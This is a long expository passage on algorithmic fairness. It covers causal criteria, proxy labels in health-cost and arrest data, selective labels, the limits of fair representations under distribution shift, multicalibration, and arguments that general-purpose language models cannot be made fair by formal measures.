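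In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, however, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) call equalised odds ultimately misleading and want criteria that suit the case and the kind of information the algorithm uses. On either view, anyone deciding whether to adjust the score needs to know which scenario produced the table.

Access to the features would not be enough. An auditor might have a spreadsheet with columns X₁, X₂ and X₃, where X₃ is always the sum of X₁ and X₂. In one scenario, X₃ is income and X₂ is income minus the group variable, X₁. In another, X₂ is a financial record and X₃ is just a total. The data are consistent with both, so the auditor has to find out what the columns mean.

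### Adverts for skilled women

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, proved a related theorem about employers who have good reason to rely on some "critical" features, such as a coding test for programmers, even if these create a disparity. They set six conditions for a measure of the disparity that the critical features do not account for. The measure should be zero if the protected attribute has no causal influence on the output, and also if every feature is critical. It should equal the whole disparity if no feature is critical, and should never increase when someone adds a feature to the critical list. It should also detect unexplained disparity both when it is visible in the statistics and when opposite effects hide it.

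No observational measure can meet all six conditions. The example of a program that decides who sees an advert for a programming job shows why. Each row below describes a quarter of the applicants.

| Applicant | Recorded test result | Sees the advert |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Pass | Yes |
| Man | Fail | No |
| Woman | Pass | No |
| Woman | Fail | Yes |

Half of the men and half of the women see the advert, so the program satisfies demographic parity. If the test results are accurate, the program shows the job to skilled men and unskilled women, and the measure should be above zero. If a clerical error swapped "pass" and "fail" in the women's records, the program undoes the error by showing the job to skilled people of both sexes, and the measure should be zero. The table is the same in both cases, so no calculation from it alone can give the right answer in both.

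Someone who cared only about equal advertising rates could reject the six conditions, and the theorem would no longer apply. But they would then have no objection when skilled women never saw the job ad.

Dutta and colleagues also offer observational measures that meet some of the conditions. One never flags a program when the protected attribute has no influence, but it would miss the case of the skilled women. Another compares men and women who have the same test result, and it would flag both the harmful program and the harmless one. An auditor can choose which mistake to risk, and the better choice depends on how serious a missed case would be.

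### What a causal graph adds

One response is to draw a causal graph of how the data arose, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use such graphs in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* to explain why the two lending scenarios differ. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

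If we accept income as a resolving variable, R* has no unresolved discrimination in Scenario II, because the only path from group membership to R* runs through income. In Scenario I, another path runs from group membership to R* through the language spoken at home, which few people would call a resolving variable for a loan. We can therefore use the graphs to distinguish two cases that no observational measure can tell apart.

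Counterfactual fairness is a stricter causal standard. Dutta and colleagues explain that it requires a model's output to stay the same when we vary the protected attribute but hold fixed the background factors that the attribute does not influence. This standard distinguishes the two advertising cases, because changing a skilled applicant's sex changes whether she sees the advert when the test results are accurate, but not when the program is undoing an error in them.

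Counterfactual fairness does not separate the lending scenarios. A counterfactually fair score must have the same distribution in every group, because it depends only on background factors unrelated to group membership. Both R* and R̃ are higher on average in group 1, so neither is counterfactually fair in either scenario. To approve of R* in one scenario and not the other, someone has to decide that income is an acceptable basis for lending.

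Someone also has to draw the arrows, and data can only partly help. We can rule out some graphs by checking which correlations appear or disappear when we hold other variables fixed. This works if no two paths cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. The two lending graphs imply different patterns of correlation, so they can produce identical data only when faithfulness fails. Baer and colleagues note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone has carefully constructed the variables, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that people who build fair predictors often construct them this way. In Scenario II, for instance, R̃ exists to cancel part of the group's influence.

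Even when faithfulness holds, the data can leave the direction of an arrow open, and the direction can change what a fair model should do. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable, such as a name, that the protected attribute influences and that we think should not affect the prediction. They require a prediction R to have the same distribution whatever value we give the proxy P by intervening:

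P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Suppose a lender treats living in a poor neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnicity, and the neighbourhood affects income X:

X = αA + βP + N

Here N is random variation, and the lender's score is R = λ₁P + λ₂X. If we set P to p, the score becomes:

R = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(αA + N)

The first term disappears if λ₁ = −λ₂β, which gives R = λ₂(X − βP). Let P = 1 for residents of the poor neighbourhood and 0 for everyone else. If residents earn 10,000 less than other members of their ethnic group, β is −10,000, and the lender should treat a resident who earns 40,000 like a non-resident who earns 50,000.

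This correction assumes that the neighbourhood lowers incomes, perhaps through its schools. If income instead determines where people can afford to live, intervening on the neighbourhood would leave income unchanged. The lender should then leave the neighbourhood out of the score and treat an income of 40,000 the same wherever the applicant lives. The same records of ethnicity, neighbourhood and income fit both graphs, so the lender needs someone who knows the city to help judge which is right. Experiments can show which way some of the arrows point, but no trial can randomly assign people a race or gender.

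### Whether a gap is justified

Knowing the cause of a gap does not always tell us whether to object to it. Kilbertus and colleagues discuss a case from the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. The records establish both results. Someone who thinks applicants chose their departments freely will give more weight to the adjusted rates, while someone who thinks the university offered too few places in the subjects women preferred will still object to the overall gap.

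The Olympic running trial from the previous section illustrates the same point, and the cause of the gap is simpler. Suppose 200 people under 40 and 200 people over 65 attempt it, and 60 of the younger group and none of the older group succeed. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and we know it arose because the organisers applied the same time limit to everyone. The results would be the same if the organisers were selecting accountants instead of distance runners, so the data alone cannot show whether the time limit is fair.

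A firm that hired accountants this way might collect more data and find that fast runners do the job slightly better, perhaps because they take less sick leave. That still would not show that the job requires running. Dutta and colleagues make a similar distinction between coding tests and reference letters for programmers. Both may predict performance, but the researchers suggest that an employer might give the test heavy weight even if it creates a gap between groups, and use the letters only to the extent that they add no gap. They assume that the critical features are already known, and acknowledge that identifying them may require domain knowledge and ethical judgement.

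How much of a disparity calls for a remedy can differ between jobs at the same firm. Suppose a company fills three posts using one model that takes in a coding test and an aptitude test. Neither test might be critical for a manager, only the coding test for a programmer, and both for a specialist. All of the disparity could then call for a remedy in hiring the manager, part of it for the programmer, and none for the specialist, even though the model and the data are the same.

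American law makes similar exceptions. The Equal Pay Act permits pay differences between men and women if merit or seniority explains them. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used aptitude tests unrelated to the job.

### Health spending and health need

Even a justified measure can mislead if the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year without using race. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

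The algorithm performed well on the label it was trained to predict, which was cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on each Black patient. Possible reasons include transport, work commitments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. An accurate prediction of spending would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

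Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They took a white patient above the 97th percentile and a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This result is easy to misread. It concerns the patients whom the algorithm flagged automatically, while enrolment also depended on doctors and administrative rules. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The swaps also used patients' actual illnesses, which a working algorithm has to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, the label made a smaller difference, though still a large one:

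| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Each share has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions, and a new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%.

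The case shows that researchers can use data to find a bad label when they have a second record to compare it with, here diagnoses and laboratory results. The comparison did not establish which label was right. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice in one respect, since the programme was partly meant to reduce spending. Someone who thinks its purpose is to help the sickest patients should prefer a measure of health.

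Recent work tries to make such checks routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a method that compares how easily a model can learn a label for different groups. The researchers report that it can identify the less biased outcome using only 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. This could be a useful warning, but the method compared only total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, which were already in the records. It could not have identified a better measure of need that nobody had collected.

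Standard checks may not detect the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity, because it reliably measures how much care people use. The objection to using cost comes from knowing that people have unequal access to care.

Clinicians' judgement and limited resources can also affect which diagnoses enter the record, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026). If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, counting diagnosed conditions would understate their needs too. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using laboratory results and vital signs, which showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. Physical measurements can be biased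 too, since the accuracy of pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, varies with skin characteristics.

### Arrests and offences

Developers of criminal risk tools have a harder problem because they rarely have a second record. They want to predict offending but observe arrests, which also depend on where the police look. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

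When a model uses arrests as a stand-in for offences, adding information can make it worse. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but the first lives where police catch half of all offences and the second lives where they catch a tenth. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about 20. If their habits persist, the second is more likely to offend again, but the first may be more likely to be arrested again. If so, a model trained on arrests and given each person's neighbourhood will give the first person the higher risk score.

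Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that, if a model's prediction is linear in a feature, dropping that feature can reduce the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. This happens when, among people who are alike in the model's other features, the feature is positively correlated with the proxy label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. When arrests are the proxy for offending, a developer can calculate the feature's correlation with arrests from the data, but has to make an assumption about its correlation with offending.

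They used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county to show how much depends on that assumption. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they kept the arrest records the same and simulated offending under a range of assumptions. A model that left out neighbourhood predicted offending better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. If people from those areas were sufficiently more likely to offend, the model that included neighbourhood predicted better.

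### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Arrest records also illustrate selective labels, which arise when an outcome enters the data only for people whom someone chose to examine. Suppose a tax office covers two towns with 1,000 taxpayers each. In the north it audits 500 people at random and finds 50 false returns, so the overall rate there is probably about 10%. In the south it audits only 100 people, all of whom inspectors already suspect, and finds 40 false returns. The 40% rate among those audited is weak evidence about the other 900. If all of them are honest, the true rate in the south is 4%, and if none of them are, it is 94%. A model trained on the audited cases could estimate that southerners are four times as likely to file false returns.

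Selective labels also hide false negatives. If the office audits only people with high risk scores, a cheat with a low score is never recorded as an error, and the false negative rate looks better than it is. An employer that hires only from the model's list has the same problem. The vendor's table lists ten qualified A applicants whom the model rejected, but the employer could not count them because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Its personnel records would let it check predictive parity, which concerns only the people selected, but not equal opportunity. Employers may therefore default to the measure that is easiest to calculate, whether or not it suits the job.

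More data of the right kind would solve this problem, unlike the ambiguity between the two lending scenarios. The tax office could audit a random sample of the remaining southerners, and a bank could lend to a few applicants below its cutoff. Someone would have to decide that the knowledge justified auditing some honest taxpayers and letting some borrowers take on debts they could not repay.

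## Does fairness achieved in one setting carry over to another?

A vendor that measures gaps between groups on its own records needs to know whether its clients will see the same gaps. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on. Some researchers have tried to guarantee fairness for any later use, and others have moved models between hospitals to see whether the gaps change.

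### Cleaning the data once

A fair representation is a transformation of data meant to make any model trained on it fair. A regulator or data owner replaces each person's record, x, with a new description, F(x), and banks or employers train their models on the descriptions alone. If F(x) contains no information about group membership, no one using it can select one group more often than the other, by accident or on purpose. Zemel and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2013, hoped it would work "in a blackbox fashion to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

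Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity once the population can change. Suppose any classifier would select some person in group A and reject some person in group B. In a population where half the people are like the first person and half are like the second, it selects everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

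If no such pair exists, the classifier either rejects all of A, so the people it selects must be in B, or selects all of B, so the people it rejects must be in A. Either way, it rejects someone in A and selects someone in B, and the same construction produces a population in which it selects all of B and none of A. Any representation that gives at least two people different descriptions allows such a classifier. The only representation that can guarantee demographic parity everywhere therefore describes everyone identically, which makes it useless.

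The population in the proof is extreme, but milder changes are common. Lechner and colleagues note that university applicants differ by programme and year, and loan applicants by branch and by the amount requested. The gap in the hiring model's selection rates would also vary from client to client.

Equalised odds can fail when the task changes, even if the population stays the same. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, an employer wants to predict who will do a job well, and some people would do one but not the other. Lechner and colleagues proved that if the groups have different base rates for at least one outcome, no representation of the data can both allow perfect prediction of each outcome and ensure that every classifier trained on it satisfies equalised odds for both tasks.

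A representation that lets the employer identify exactly the good workers also lets the bank lend to exactly those people, and that lending rule would have to satisfy equalised odds for repayment. The employer could likewise hire exactly the people who would repay, and that hiring rule would have to satisfy equalised odds for job performance. Within each group, let a be the share who would only repay, b the share who would do both, c the share who would only work well, and d the share who would do neither. The lending requirement makes b/(a + b) and c/(c + d) the same in both groups, and the hiring requirement does the same for b/(b + c) and a/(a + d). If none of the shares is zero, these equations fix the ratios between all four. The groups must then have identical shares, and so equal base rates, which contradicts the assumption. The cases with a zero share work similarly.

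This theorem protects against an odd user, a bank that lends to good workers instead of to people who will repay. Lechner and colleagues call a user who sets out to discriminate "malicious". A bank that predicted repayment perfectly from the data would satisfy equalised odds, because it would make no errors in either group. A more modest guarantee may therefore still be possible.

### Guarantees for a fixed population

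In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) consider a data owner who sells records of people's online activity without knowing whether buyers will predict loan defaults or political views. They describe a representation by two numbers based on total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. α is the distance between the two groups' representations, so a small α means the representations reveal little about group membership. β is one minus the distance between the representations of people with the outcome and people without it, so a small β means the outcome is easy to predict.

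Shen and colleagues proved that α and β together limit seven kinds of unfairness, including violations of demographic parity, equalised odds and forms of calibration, and that the limits shrink in proportion to α and β. For demographic parity, the limit is α. If α is 0.05, the selection rates of any classifier a buyer trains can differ between groups by at most five percentage points, whatever the classifier predicts.

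A low α can make some prediction errors unavoidable. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B were qualified. A representation that let an employer identify every qualified applicant would have an α of at least 0.3, because selecting exactly those people creates a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. The data owner has to accept either some unfairness or some prediction errors.

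Unlike the impossibility proof for demographic parity, these results assume that the population does not change. Shen and colleagues say that their bounds hold without distribution shift, whereas Lechner and colleagues let the distribution shift arbitrarily. A data owner therefore doesn't need to know the buyers' tasks, but does need to know which people the buyers will apply their models to. The theorem about the bank and the employer holds even without a shift, and Shen and colleagues avoid it by guaranteeing only approximate fairness, on tasks that the representation predicts well.

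It is also unclear when removing group information helps anyone. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, call a fair representation "effective" if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and "harmless" if it keeps everything useful for prediction in deployment. For example, with enough data, an ordinary model trained to diagnose skin lesions from photographs uses the patient's skin colour only if it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data. If the deployment data have the same distribution, skin colour helps there too, and removing it makes the predictions worse.

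A fair representation can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the training data contain a bias that is absent where the system is used. Anyone who removes group information assumes that the two settings differ in this way. Jones and colleagues add that a difference in how common a disease is, or in how it looks, can be legitimate, and that a domain expert would have to judge each case.

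### Which gaps survive a move

A model can keep some of its fairness properties in a new setting if the right things stay constant. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions for three of them. If X stands for the features the model uses, the demographic parity gap stays the same when each group has the same mix of features in both settings:

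P(X | G, old setting) = P(X | G, new setting)

The equalised odds gap stays the same when this holds among people with the same outcome:

P(X | Y, G, old setting) = P(X | Y, G, new setting)

The third condition concerns errors. If P(Y | X) is the same in both settings, a person with given features is equally likely to be misclassified in either. A group's average accuracy can still change, because a larger share of the group may be hard to classify in the new setting.

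The second condition allows base rates to change. For example, a new client's group B may contain twice as many qualified applicants as before, while qualified and unqualified people still have the same kinds of records.

| Group B | Original client | New client |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of applicants selected | 24% | 38% |
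| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 67% | 84% |

If group A has not changed, equalised odds still holds. The gap in selection rates falls from 21 points to 7, and the gap in predictive parity from 22 to 5. The vendor could estimate the new base rate before anyone learned who was qualified. The model selects 38% of the group, so the base rate is (38 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 40%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses this kind of shift and proposes an algorithm that estimates each group's new base rate before choosing thresholds. The estimate would be wrong if qualified applicants at the new client had different records, perhaps because many had changed careers.

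The same reasoning applies to which group information a fair representation should remove. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compare two kinds of invariance in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* Marginal invariance makes the distribution of representations the same in each group, which implies demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance makes it the same across groups only among people with the same outcome, which implies equalised odds. They proved that a change in base rates preserves class-conditional invariance but can break marginal invariance.

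The researchers trained models on data with equal base rates, then removed up to 75% of one group's positive cases from the test data. Under marginal invariance, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalised odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03, while the demographic parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. These artificial shifts changed only the base rates, so they test the theory under the conditions it assumes.

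Marginal invariance can also create unfairness in the original setting. On one dataset with unequal base rates, Parikh and colleagues cut the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalised odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. It can also reduce accuracy, because if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. For the vendor's original client, that difference is 30 points. The existing model, which violates demographic parity, has a lower total of 27 points, misclassifying 15% of group A and 12% of group B.

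### Skin photographs and intensive care

Real settings often differ in several ways at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using 12,024 cases from 17 clinical sites in two American states. They counted a prediction as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. On other American cases, accuracy was similar across groups, with a gap of at most 1.05% between age groups, so a developer who saw only these results would have had good reason to call the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap between age groups was 12.86%.

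To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the data so that its causes matched in the two countries, then tested whether the variable itself still differed. Every part of the data had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the United States. Three skin conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs differed too. For one condition, older women had a median of five images each in Colombia and three in the United States. None of the requirements for fairness to transfer were met.

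In their second case, they moved a model between units within one American hospital. The model used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days. They took the records of 17,641 patients from general medical, surgical and trauma intensive care units, trained the model on 80% of them and held back 10% for testing. They then compared the test results with those for 10,442 patients from the two cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1% to 2.7%. The largest gap between age groups was about 7% in both places, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 badly in the general units and well in the cardiac units. A vendor that reported only the size of the gap would have missed this reversal, which resembles one that Amsterdam later saw in its welfare model.

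Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units, where the accuracy gap fell from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4%. This was probably because the model had no access to the reason for admission, which influenced the patients' treatment, existing illnesses and length of stay. Removing every feature affected by the move to cardiac units would not have worked either, because the model would have had nothing left to predict from.

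These two cases show how badly a transfer can go, but not how often transfers fail. The test for shifts also has limited power in small samples, so finding no difference is weak evidence that a feature is safe to use.

### Chest X-rays

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide broader evidence in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together). For each combination of task and grouping, they varied the training method, settings and random seed. They then tested the models on a combined dataset from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by comparing how often the models missed disease in different groups.

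Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 pairs of a condition and a demographic grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combined grouping by sex and race. Fairness in Boston was a useful guide in about half of the pairs, but a developer could not have known which half without data from the other hospitals.

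A model that treats two groups almost equally in one setting can treat them unequally in another. One model, trained on Californian X-rays to recognise patients with no disease, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at nearly the same rate in California. In Boston, that error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them.

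Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller fairness gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This fits Jones and colleagues' argument. If a model uses age as a shortcut for predicting disease, and the link between age and disease is different at the next hospital, the shortcut fails there.

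Later work complicates that advice. In the 2026 experiments by Parikh and colleagues, an ordinary model for detecting fluid in the lungs encoded patients' sex almost perfectly. Making sex much harder to recover cut the equalised odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05 with little loss of accuracy, but the calibration gap between men and women grew from 0.01 to 0.10. Class-conditional invariance reduced the equalised odds gap to 0.02 but still harmed calibration. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits partly because their methods left some demographic information in place. They recommend keeping as much of this information as accurate and fair prediction requires.

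Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested newer foundation models, which developers train on large image collections and then adapt to particular tasks. When the researchers erased the demographic information that a simple linear model could recover, the rates at which the models called sick patients healthy differed less between age groups. Neither this study nor Parikh and colleagues' tested models at a different hospital, so the evidence that less demographic information helps fairness transfer still comes mainly from the 2024 results.

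Changing the training data may work better. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on Californian chest X-rays and added its synthetic images to the training set. On a dataset from another institution, the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6% and accuracy improved. They used no data from the second institution, so the result is evidence that a developer can prepare for an unseen setting. But this was only one outside dataset, and it had no race labels, so nobody could check whether the race gap had narrowed too. In their dermatology experiments, the generator had already learned from unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian test populations, so those settings were not entirely unseen.

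### Multicalibration and unknown populations

The best theoretical case for designing a fair system before knowing where it will be used starts from a problem Hu raised about calibration. A score can be calibrated for group B and still mislead an employer about older applicants in that group. Multicalibration addresses this by requiring a model's predictions to be accurate on average within each of many overlapping groups. A training algorithm looks for a group in which the predictions are systematically wrong, corrects them, and repeats until no group's error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

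The stricter version applies the requirement separately to each band of people with similar scores. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses this version for hospital patients, with groups such as Asian women. It allows an error of one percentage point in each band and ignores any group with less than 0.1% of the sample.

Of the 24 applicants from group B in the earlier example who had a score of 67%, ten of the 12 younger ones were qualified and six of the 12 older ones were. Multicalibration by age would raise the younger applicants' scores to 83% and lower the older applicants' scores to 50%. If three quarters of such applicants at a new client are older, and the same share of each age group is qualified as before, 58% of them will be qualified overall. The original model would still predict 67%, while the corrected predictions would average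 58%. The vendor did not need to know the client's age mix, because it had already corrected the predictions for both age groups.

Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), turned this idea into a general theorem. Let p(X) be the model's prediction and w(X) the number of times more common a set of features is in the new population than in the old one. If the link between features and outcomes stays the same, the average error in the new population equals a weighted average error in the old one:

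E_new[Y − p(X)] = E_old[w(X)(Y − p(X))]

The version of multicalibration that Kim and colleagues use requires the following for every weighting function c in a chosen collection:

|E_old[c(X)(Y − p(X))]| ≤ α

Here α is the tolerance. If w is in the collection, the model's average prediction in the new population is within α of the true average. If the collection contains only an approximation of w, the possible error grows as the approximation gets worse. Kim and colleagues call a model universally adaptable if, in any new population, it estimates averages nearly as well as the standard method of reweighting the old data to resemble that population. Unlike reweighting, which needs a new calculation for every population, the multicalibrated model needs to be trained only once.

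This guarantee covers many unknown populations, but it concerns average predictions and does not ensure equal selection rates or equal error rates. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the theory by showing that a multicalibrated model also stays multicalibrated, to some extent, when only the mix of features changes. That would suit a vendor that supplies probabilities and lets its clients set the thresholds, as Scantamburlo and colleagues recommend.

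Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys. They used the first, with 20,050 adults, to predict deaths over 15 years in the second, which had a different mix of people. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Group | Actual death rate in second survey | Error of reweighting | Error of ordinary model | Error of multicalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
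| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2% | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Black | 18.9% | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The multicalibrated model was the most accurate overall and had no very large errors in these groups. But it was worse than the ordinary model for the oldest people, and its error of 1.8 points for the youngest was large compared with a death rate of 2.2%. Reweighting also did better in some groups when Kim and colleagues fitted it to each group separately.

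The choice of collection also matters, because it is in effect a guess about how future populations will differ. In a second test, Kim and colleagues predicted voting in the 2014 midterm elections under increasingly extreme artificial shifts. When the algorithm searched for errors with decision trees, which group people using sharp cutoffs, it handled shifts of the same form but made considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth curve.

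### When the same features have different consequences

No collection of this kind can protect a model if the link between features and outcomes changes. Suppose fewer of the older applicants have the skills that the new client's job requires, so that only 30% of those with this score are qualified instead of 50%. Then 43% of all applicants are qualified, but the multicalibrated model still predicts 58%. The old records could not have revealed the mistake. A model that predicts arrests could fail in the same way if it were used in a town with heavier policing.

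Such changes are common. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that they are especially prevalent in tabular data because relevant variables are often missing. Most hiring and lending models use this kind of data. *Beyond reweighting* (2025) compared results for four hypotheses across 13 panels of participants from academic and commercial sources. Adjusting for the participants' measured characteristics was not enough to explain why results differed between panels. These findings cast doubt on the assumption that Kim and colleagues need, although they did not come from tests of fairness.

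The 2024 work partly solves this by defining the groups by outcomes as well as features. A model that is multicalibrated for such groups relies on relationships that hold across all the settings in its training data. The developer therefore needs records from several settings, and has no assurance about a new setting that differs in some other way.

Data from the client's setting can show whether the link has changed. Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting some of this data early, from places where a developer expects to deploy a system, and first running the system there without letting it influence care. Yang and colleagues want hospitals to keep monitoring performance in each group after deployment. Both proposals depend on the hospital recording which group each patient belongs to, but four of the six X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used did not include race.

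## General-purpose models, whose uses cannot be listed in advance

A vendor of hiring software can at least guess who its clients will be and ask some of them for data. The developer of a large language model cannot, because its users may want help with tasks as different as a loan decision, a love letter and a medical record. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can make such a model fair in general by any non-trivial formal measure. They do not prove this mathematically, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy these measures. Some of the obstacles they describe are matters of principle, and others are practical.

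### The case against a generally fair language model

One approach to fairness is to keep protected attributes out of a model's inputs. When married couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Protected attributes are harder to remove from text than from a lender's table, where gender is a column that can be deleted. Anthis and colleagues imagine a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy time on a trip to South America. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" hides her origin, but it also removes the clue that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Less obvious signals are even harder to remove, and language models can guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts.

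A model that knew nothing about sex, religion or nationality could not understand much of what people write, so these attributes cannot be hidden from a general-purpose model, even in principle. Little is lost as a result, because hiding an attribute is a weak safeguard even in tabular data, as Amazon's delivery areas showed, and most fairness measures do not require it. A deployer can still remove names and pronouns from the documents it gives a model for a particular decision.

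Anthis and colleagues also point out that a system made of fair components can still be unfair, a result they credit to the computer scientists Dwork and Ilvento. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen CVs and another to score recorded interviews, and hires everyone who passes both. Each model passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, so each satisfies demographic parity. But if both models pass the same 50 men and only 25 of the same women, the employer hires 50 men and 25 women. Language models are often combined in this way, for example when a chatbot passes a request to an image generator. The developer of one component therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is fair. Anyone with access to the finished system can still test it, as this employer could by counting the men and women it hires.

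Another argument concerns fairness to the people who produce information. A search engine can treat cafés fairly by giving similar ones similar exposure. But if someone asks a chatbot how to roast coffee beans, it may draw on websites it was trained on without sending them any visitors, which leaves no exposure to distribute. Anthis and colleagues conclude that language models can make such measures obsolete. That seems a reason to look for a new measure, perhaps of payment or credit, rather than evidence that fairness to producers is impossible.

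They argue mainly from the variety of populations and uses. Group measures compare rates within a particular population, but a language model has no single population. Lechner and colleagues' theorem already rules out a guarantee for every population. Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's gender, but someone who wants help with an email about a sexist manager needs the model to take gender into account, and a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. If a developer removed every attribute that any use ought to ignore, the model would have too little information to be useful for anything.

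Testing every combination of use, country and group would be a huge task. Suppose a developer wants to cover 50 uses in 30 countries, and six attributes with three values each. The attributes define 3⁶ = 729 intersecting groups, so the plan needs more than a million tests. A computer can run that many, but it is harder to decide what fair treatment means for each use in each country. Someone has to make those 1,500 decisions before any test can have a right answer. The problem is the amount of work, which a developer can reduce by starting with the most common or dangerous uses.

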